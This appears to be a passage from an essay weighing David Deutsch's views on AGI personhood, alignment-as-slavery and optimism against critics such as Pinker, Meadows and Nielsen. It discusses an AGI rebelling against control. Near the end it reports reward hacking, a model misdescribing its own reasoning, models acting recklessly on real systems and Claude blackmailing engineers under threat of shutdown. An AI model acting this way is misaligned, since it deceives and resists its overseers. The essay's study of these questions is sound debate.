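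Deutsch is right that copying an AGI isn't free, but cheap copying would still cause trouble for elections. Raising a human voter takes eighteen years, while an AGI could produce another adult as soon as it could afford the hardware. A party of AGIs could outvote everyone else within one electoral term, and it isn't obvious that goodwill would solve the problem.

Pinker also questioned whether such a system would feel anything. If it doesn't suffer, forcing it to work isn't slavery in the sense that matters morally. Deutsch said that the "general" in AGI includes feelings. A computer could also simulate the brain's chemistry, and he considers it dualism to suppose that feeling needs anything beyond the computation. Pinker answered that feeling might depend on what brains are made of, without any nonphysical substance, and that nobody could ever settle the question. Deutsch's case for rights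 is therefore weaker than his case for the possibility of AGI. Even if a program can do everything a person can do, that alone doesn't establish that it can suffer, though it would be reckless to assume that it can't.

Deutsch thinks nobody wrongs ChatGPT by switching it off, because it isn't creative. In *The Deutsch Files I*, he said of chatbots that "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong". If he holds to that test, he has to regard any chatbot that passes it as creative, and then consider whether it is a person and whether its developers are doing what he condemns.

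### Upbringing and revolt

Deutsch compares creating an AGI to raising a child. People have to do their own learning, so "programming" an AGI that is already running would amount to educating it. He told Pinker that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join society would be a crime against both humanity and the AGI. He argued that societies are already very good at this, since at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to civilization.

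That figure is a guess, and it is based on humans, who share a long evolutionary history and can't copy themselves. Deutsch would say that culture and ideas, rather than instinct, made those children decent. But parents have only ever raised children with human ancestors, and he offers little evidence that their success rate would hold for AGIs.

Deutsch told Cowen that his main worry about AGIs is that people will enslave them. Developers might add code that stops an AGI from thinking certain thoughts, such as how many paper clips it could make today. Deutsch predicts that this would make the AGI much less creative, leave its remaining creativity as dangerous as before, and give it a moral justification for rebelling. In his conversation with Pinker, he said that a slave revolt is the most plausible way an AGI disaster could happen, though he guessed that people would avoid the mistake of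 enslaving AGIs.

Deutsch's prediction to Cowen was about slaves who are "potentially more powerful than their masters". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGIs and humans are equal in every important sense, and in saying it Deutsch concedes Häggström's point that minds that can understand the same things can still differ greatly in power.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein reach a similar conclusion without relying on the idea of universal explainers. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib says that how very capable AIs treat people will depend significantly on how people treat them, and that treating AIs as property, as the present system does, probably makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone who doubts that AIs feel anything can still accept this argument on prudential grounds, but giving AIs rights only helps if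 they want something those rights would protect.

### Can a creative machine be obedient?

Pinker doubts that they would. Following David Hume, he holds that what a system wants is separate from how much it knows or how well it reasons. He writes on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, and has to be built into a system from outside. A machine might serve people contentedly forever if nobody had given it a desire for freedom, even though slaveholders were wrong to say that their slaves were happy. The orthogonality thesis relies on the same separation of goals from intelligence, although Pinker finds the paper-clip scenario preposterous.

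Deutsch answered that "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient". He imagined asking somebody in 1900 what knowledge people would need to produce as much electricity as they wanted in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built in 1900 that was incapable of thinking of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch argues that any set of permitted ideas that the builders fixed in advance would eventually prevent discoveries in the same way.

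Pinker accepted this for knowledge and asked why it should apply to goals. Deutsch replied that the machine would have to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy, and would need values to do so. It would also have to be able to change those values, he argued, or it would get stuck once it had exhausted the possibilities of the morality its builders gave it.

In the uranium example, the goal is plentiful electricity from beginning to end. Steam and solar energy are means to that goal, and the machine can give up on one and try the other because it still wants electricity. The example shows that builders shouldn't restrict what a machine can think about, but not that they must let it stop caring about what they asked for.

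Deutsch could improve the example by noting that the discoverers of radioactivity weren't looking for a way to power cities. A machine that cared only about electricity might never have studied uranium. That is a good argument for giving a machine curiosity and several goals to weigh against each other, but it could still have a fixed commitment not to harm people, just as many creative scientists have never seriously considered murder. The commitment would have to restrict the machine's actions but not its thoughts, because a machine that couldn't think about city-destroying explosives might also have missed nuclear power.

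A better reason for leaving goals open is Deutsch's view that objectives are ideas and can contain errors. Even a rule against harming people needs interpretation, and a mind that could never revise its interpretation would be stuck with its builders' mistakes. This makes permanently fixed goals look unwise, but it doesn't show that they are incompatible with creativity. A machine that can revise its morality can also make it worse.

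Humans are the only clear example of creative minds, and Cowen pointed out that nature has given most of them a near-irresistible interest in food, sex and status. Deutsch replied by citing the people burnt at the stake in Oxford because they would not give way in a doctrinal dispute. They show that people can override what evolution built into them, but people who never do so can be creative too. Cowen also asked whether it would be acceptable to bind AGIs to their preferences no more tightly than nature binds humans. Deutsch said yes, though he denied that nature has enslaved anyone. So he has no objection to an AGI that starts life strongly inclined to be kind, provided that it can think its way out of the inclination. Many people who work on alignment would welcome that inclination, but they worry that the AGI could think its way out of it.

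Häggström objects to calling alignment slavery because he thinks the same reasoning would condemn parents who raise their children to share their values. His critic replied that the wrong is denying a mind the freedom to think and choose. Häggström answered that an aligned AGI could think anything a human can, and that its goals would be its own in the same sense as a person's, which come from genes, upbringing and other experiences.

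The comparison with children works against the blanket charge of slavery, and Deutsch can hardly reject the comparison, since he wants AGIs to grow up as members of our culture. But it doesn't justify every method. Most people would be appalled by parents who had a device implanted in their daughter's brain to stop her from ever disagreeing with them, which is close to what Deutsch described to Cowen. Developers who shape a system's values before it can think, however, don't overrule anybody, just as genes don't overrule a child who doesn't exist yet. Deutsch's complaint is much stronger against developers who block the thoughts of a mind that is already running, or who design one that could never question what they gave it.

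## The principle turned against AI doom, and the replies

Some critics of AI doom use Deutsch's principle of optimism to argue that people will cope with dangerous AI as they have coped with other dangers. Others use his views on creativity and persons to argue that a hostile superintelligence is far off, impossible or open to reason. The principle applies to every problem, so it doesn't show how serious a problem misaligned AI is. But if his views on creativity and persons are right, misaligned AI could be much less of a problem.

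### Borrowing the optimism

Pinker told Walker that the epigraph of his book *Enlightenment Now* is Deutsch's claim that people can solve any problem, given the right knowledge, unless the laws of nature forbid it. He likes the claim because it gives a reason to expect progress that doesn't depend on a cheerful temperament. When he argues about AI, though, he mostly relies on other ideas. He thinks of intelligence as a set of mechanisms suited to particular problems, not a substance that a machine could have more and more of. He also thinks that only a large network of people can build a very sophisticated system, and that the system is therefore subject to the ordinary constraints on companies and institutions. He was less sure about somebody using AI to engineer a virus, and said we don't know whether the defenders would outsmart the attackers, a question that Deutsch's principle also leaves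 open.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) gives Deutsch far more prominence in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, quoting him as saying "We have a duty to be optimistic" and listing him among the patron saints of techno-optimism. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem. He says that a campaign of demoralisation has run for decades under names such as "existential risk", and that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder.

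Deutsch's position differs from Andreessen's. Deutsch credits Popper with the idea that we have a duty to be optimistic, and by knowledge he means moral and political knowledge as well as technology. Andreessen also calls AI a "universal problem solver", but Deutsch thinks this is true only of people. In the rest of the manifesto's quotation, the future is open and everyone is responsible for it. People responsible for the future might decide to build a machine later, or not at all, so the quotation gives no reason to hurry.

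### Borrowing the theory of persons

Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's work, made a series of videos attacking *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon reaches superintelligence. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about AI risk, supports his argument. Its author had believed for about a decade that superintelligence was the greatest threat to humanity, but changed his mind after reading Deutsch. He now argues that language models only remix their training text and that more computing power won't turn them into persons. He also argues that a real AGI would be a person, and that if it understood the world better than humans do, it should understand morality better too.

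The essay also uses Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would amount to making it. This is a good argument against forecasting what people will discover, but a weaker one against forecasting how fast a measured ability will improve. It also applies to optimists, since it implies that nobody can foresee that AI will remain a tool for decades.

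Yarrow, an admiring reader of the essay, regards Deutsch's arguments as "creative conjecture rather than settled truth", though much better conjecture than the usual case for AI risk. Yarrow looked for academic philosophers who had examined *The Beginning of Infinity* and found few. The essay's author agreed that all knowledge is conjectural. He also withdrew his suggestion that the policy proposals in *AI 2027* were cynical, and disagreed with Hall on that point. If Deutsch's theory is a conjecture that few outside experts have tried to refute, it is a weak basis for dismissing a risk of extinction.

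Hall's position is less clear. According to *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch’s Framework and Brett Hall’s Defense*, he said in a video that only humans have explanatory creativity, and admitted that he couldn't prove it. When the blogger asked what would count against this, Hall said that he hadn't meant to limit universal explainers to humans, and that it is a mistake to demand falsifiability in philosophy. The blogger replied that a claim about what physical systems can do is empirical. That reply is right for the dispute over AI doom, because nobody can use the theory to predict what AI systems won't do and also exempt it from tests on AI systems.

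Richard Meadows offers a more careful argument in *Why I am No Longer an AI Doomer* (2025), on his blog Deep Dish. He separates intelligence, the ability to solve a broad range of problems, from agency and creativity. ChatGPT has intelligence but no agency, while even an amoeba is an agent. Agents act to keep themselves intact, as when a person's body relaxes the capillaries to bring down high blood pressure. A language model has nothing comparable to maintain, so Meadows thinks it has no reason to act on its own. He adds Deutsch's claim that it can't create explanations, and concludes that current methods won't lead to AGI.

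Meadows also argued that any mind able to create explanations would converge on good moral ones. He acknowledged that humans are a difficulty for this argument, since they can create explanations and, by his estimate, have bred and killed about two trillion animals since factory farming began.

### Starships and driverless cars

Deutsch's advice on safety depends more on his view of creativity than on the principle of optimism. Walker cited an estimate that there were about 300 AI researchers for every person working on AGI safety, and asked whether that was the right ratio. Deutsch compared an AGI safety researcher today to a starship safety researcher, saying that nobody knows what technology starships will use, so nobody can know how it might go wrong.

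Deutsch considers the safety of existing AI a separate and "much more boring" subject. His example is the driverless car. People will argue about whether it must kill ten times or a hundred times fewer people than human drivers, and once they settle on a standard, engineers can meet it. He said that no technology is completely safe, and that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day of its public demonstration. Pinker agreed, and added that safety is mostly part of what it means for a machine to work, just as nobody thinks of brakes as a safety feature added to a car.

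The comparison with starships depends on Deutsch's belief that AGI is far away and will be very different from today's systems. But he has also suggested that only a single idea may be missing, and he holds that nobody can foresee new ideas. If both are true, somebody could have the idea next year. Deutsch's plan for keeping AGIs from becoming enemies of civilization assumes that people will notice in time that AGI is close. He told Pinker that when people are on the brink of AGI, they will have to change their laws, including those on education.

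### Putting a number on doom

Many people who discuss AI risk ask one another for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. Deutsch thinks the question is a trap. Somebody who answers zero or one is claiming that no evidence could change their mind, while somebody who answers one in a million will be told that this is much too high for the end of civilization and that no sacrifice is too great to avoid it. He says the whole argument is then about what is in a person's brain, although the real outcome depends on vast numbers of unknown influences. He would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular kind of machine.

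Part of this objection applies only to people who think extinction is infinitely bad, since only then would a one-in-a-million chance of it justify any sacrifice. People can worry about AI without thinking that, just as they track asteroids without spending everything they have on it.

Pinker partly defended the numbers. He thinks stating one's confidence as a number is a useful discipline, especially for people who have to bet on it. He had been following a prediction market on whether the president of Harvard would have to resign by the end of the year, and its price moved sensibly with events. He also cited research by Philip Tetlock, who found that forecasters who use numbers and adjust them regularly do better than pundits with big ideas. But Pinker conceded that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" people may be picking numbers at random, and he left open whether AI doom is such a case.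 Deutsch replied that prediction markets reward knowledge, not feelings. He had once bought shares in Apple when everyone expected it to go bankrupt, because he thought he knew something they didn't.

Pinker's defence works best for questions like the one about Harvard, where forecasters soon find out whether they were right and can build up a record. They can't do this for human extinction, and nobody could collect on a bet that it would happen. Deutsch is therefore mostly right that p(doom) measures very little, but the danger might still be large even if nobody can measure it.

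The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), takes the risk very seriously but rejects the concept of p(doom). He finds it misleading because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make, and he was frustrated to hear people at AI companies quote their own estimates as if they couldn't affect what happens.

### A soluble problem with a deadline

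Nielsen also shares some of Deutsch's suspicion of pessimists. As a boy he thought nuclear war likely and worried about overpopulation. Later he noticed how many dire predictions had failed, and came to see a kind of hubris in confusing "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". For decades he expected unforeseen progress to make worries about superintelligence obsolete too, but by 2023 he thought the problem was rapidly getting worse. His change of mind illustrates that the principle leaves out how soon anyone will have the right knowledge, though he was not writing against Deutsch.

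Timing matters more for extinction than for most problems because people usually learn from their mistakes. After the locomotive killed a member of parliament, engineers could still make railways safer. If an AI killed everyone, or took permanent control, nobody could correct the error. People would have to get this right beforehand, by studying smaller failures and reasoning about larger ones, instead of waiting for an accident to learn from. There is some hope of doing so, since people learned how to defend themselves against asteroids without first losing a city to one.

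In a later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) compares denying such risks to learning that one has cancer and deciding to "choose optimism" and carry on as before. He is criticizing people who want to accelerate AI and deny that it could be catastrophic. The comparison is a fair criticism of them but not of Deutsch, who also condemns blind optimism.

Another of Nielsen's ideas challenges Deutsch more, although Nielsen presents it as a general worry. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one, but nobody suspected nuclear chain reactions either until physicists understood a great deal about atoms. Nielsen thinks fire might have been such a recipe if the air contained much more oxygen. He also thinks a superintelligence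 would probably speed up the discovery of any that exist. If no defence worked against one, the only protection might be to avoid the research that leads to it.

Deutsch could reply that knowing which research to avoid is also knowledge. That would save the principle, but he would then have to accept that people sometimes protect themselves by not finding something out. He already accepts part of this. He told Pinker that nuclear weapons in the hands of enlightened countries have given us decades to suppress hostile states. He also said that such weapons keep getting cheaper, and that unless people learn how to spread the Enlightenment to bad actors, "we're doomed".

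### Work on alignment, and whether to slow down

Alignment is itself a problem that takes knowledge to solve. Anyone who accepts the principle of optimism therefore has reason to work on it, and to distrust people who call it hopeless without naming a law of nature that would prevent a solution.

People who accept everything Deutsch says about problems and knowledge could still disagree about whether to slow AI down in the meantime. The condemned man in Deutsch's story got his chance by winning a year's delay, and supporters of a pause could say they want the same for humanity. Opponents can answer that he lost nothing by waiting, whereas a pause in AI could delay cures for people who are dying now.

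When Walker asked for a technology that people should halt or slow, Deutsch granted that there might sometimes be a case for a moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. But he worried that bad actors would ignore it if doing so gave them a military advantage. That is a serious objection to a pause on AI, though its strength depends on who the rivals are and whether anyone can check what they are doing.

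Nielsen points out that even work on alignment may hasten the arrival of more dangerous AI, because it makes AI systems more useful to customers and more attractive to investors. He also thinks people can easily remove the safeguards. He admits he is torn about whether such work does more good than harm.

### What Meadows conceded

Deutsch told Pinker that runaway self-improvement was one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. To get better hardware, an AI would need to do science, and its experiments would take time however fast it thought. Meadows had hoped for something similar, suggesting that an AGI would have to test its theories against physical reality, which might leave people enough time to start talking to it.

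Hundreds of readers responded, and Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* answers the best of them. A reader called Jacob pointed out that human serial killers think slowly and that other people can imprison them, whereas an AGI with similar values would be a much bigger problem. Meadows then discussed the question on the Increments podcast, whose hosts are friends of his and admirers of Popper. One host, Vaden, argued that a person with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon. Nobody knows for certain why people sleep, he said, and an AGI trying to find out would still have to recruit participants and build apparatus. The other host, Ben Chugg, replied that people still do most of their creative thinking in their heads. If there were a second Earth where everyone had a silicon brain running near the speed of light, he would expect the two societies to diverge rapidly.

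Meadows sided with Chugg for a Popperian reason. If knowledge grows through conjecture and criticism, he argued, much of the work is thinking, and an AGI that had read every book could do an enormous amount of it before it needed another experiment. The argument is awkward for Deutsch because it starts from his own account of how knowledge grows.

This argument is stronger in some subjects than in others. Nielsen notes that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't tell anyone how the human body works, since that depends on accidents of evolution that people have to discover by observation. In fields that already have accurate theories, people can discover a lot by reasoning alone. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, was worked out from existing ideas about computation. A fast AGI might therefore have to wait years for a drug trial and still be far ahead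 of everyone in computer security.

Meadows moved "slightly closer to the doomer camp" without abandoning his position. He still thinks that language models won't lead to AGI, and that an AGI could teach people whatever it knew. But he now says that speed of thought might make AGI "a categorically different kind of being". He is also more willing than Deutsch's followers to appeal to precaution, because ruin is irreversible. He would like people to get very capable AI tools but, for now, to fail to create a successor species.

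He also retreated on the orthogonality thesis, calling his earlier argument "pretty confused". He still defended the claim that an intelligent being could always explain its goals, but his reader Ali Afroz had pointed out that a machine that turned everything into paper clips could explain its goals too.

### Harm from something that isn't a person

Afroz also objected that people fear an AI that *acts* like a superintelligent agent, and that it doesn't matter whether the goals are really its own. This objection applies to everyone who takes comfort in the claim that today's AI has no will of its own. Meadows answers that language models won't become general agents. That is a prediction about their capabilities, and their lack of inner desires does little to support it, since a chess engine can win without wanting anything.

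Another of Meadows's readers, Sonnie Bailey, was more worried about AI that is clearly not an agent. Bailey thought such a system could, without intent or creativity, make it much easier to engineer a catastrophic biological agent or magnify the mistakes of well-meaning people. Meadows had already listed such dangers in his first post, where he called them "mundane" but added that they could still be very bad.

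Nielsen makes the same point in general terms, without mentioning Deutsch's theory of persons. Nielsen argues that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do immense damage if it belonged to a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to obtain weapons to kill nearly everyone. The fundamental issue, in this view, is how much power the system confers, whoever controls it. Häggström's objection to Deutsch, that equal understanding doesn't mean equal power, concerned AGIs that are persons. A tool is in one way worse, because it has no mind that an argument could change.

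### Evidence from language models

The behaviour of language models gives each side some evidence. Jacob, the reader who brought up serial killers with Meadows, also pointed out that developers have only rudimentary ways of seeing inside a model and can't rely on its own account of its reasoning. In his example, the model Claude solved an arithmetic problem by an unusual method, then described the conventional one.

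Another reader, Igor, was worried overall but saw some grounds for hope. One known fault is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Faults like that make a product worse, so companies notice them early and have a reason to fix them. Models also tend to write a lot about their plans, which Igor thought useful even when the account isn't fully accurate.

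In September the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about tests in which its models had entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

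Meadows discounts a much-discussed test in which Claude blackmailed engineers after a threat to shut it down. He says the researchers had deliberately prompted it to play a role. If so, the test is poor evidence that the model wanted to survive. But even without wanting anything, a model that played the same role in real use, with access to someone's email, could do serious damage.
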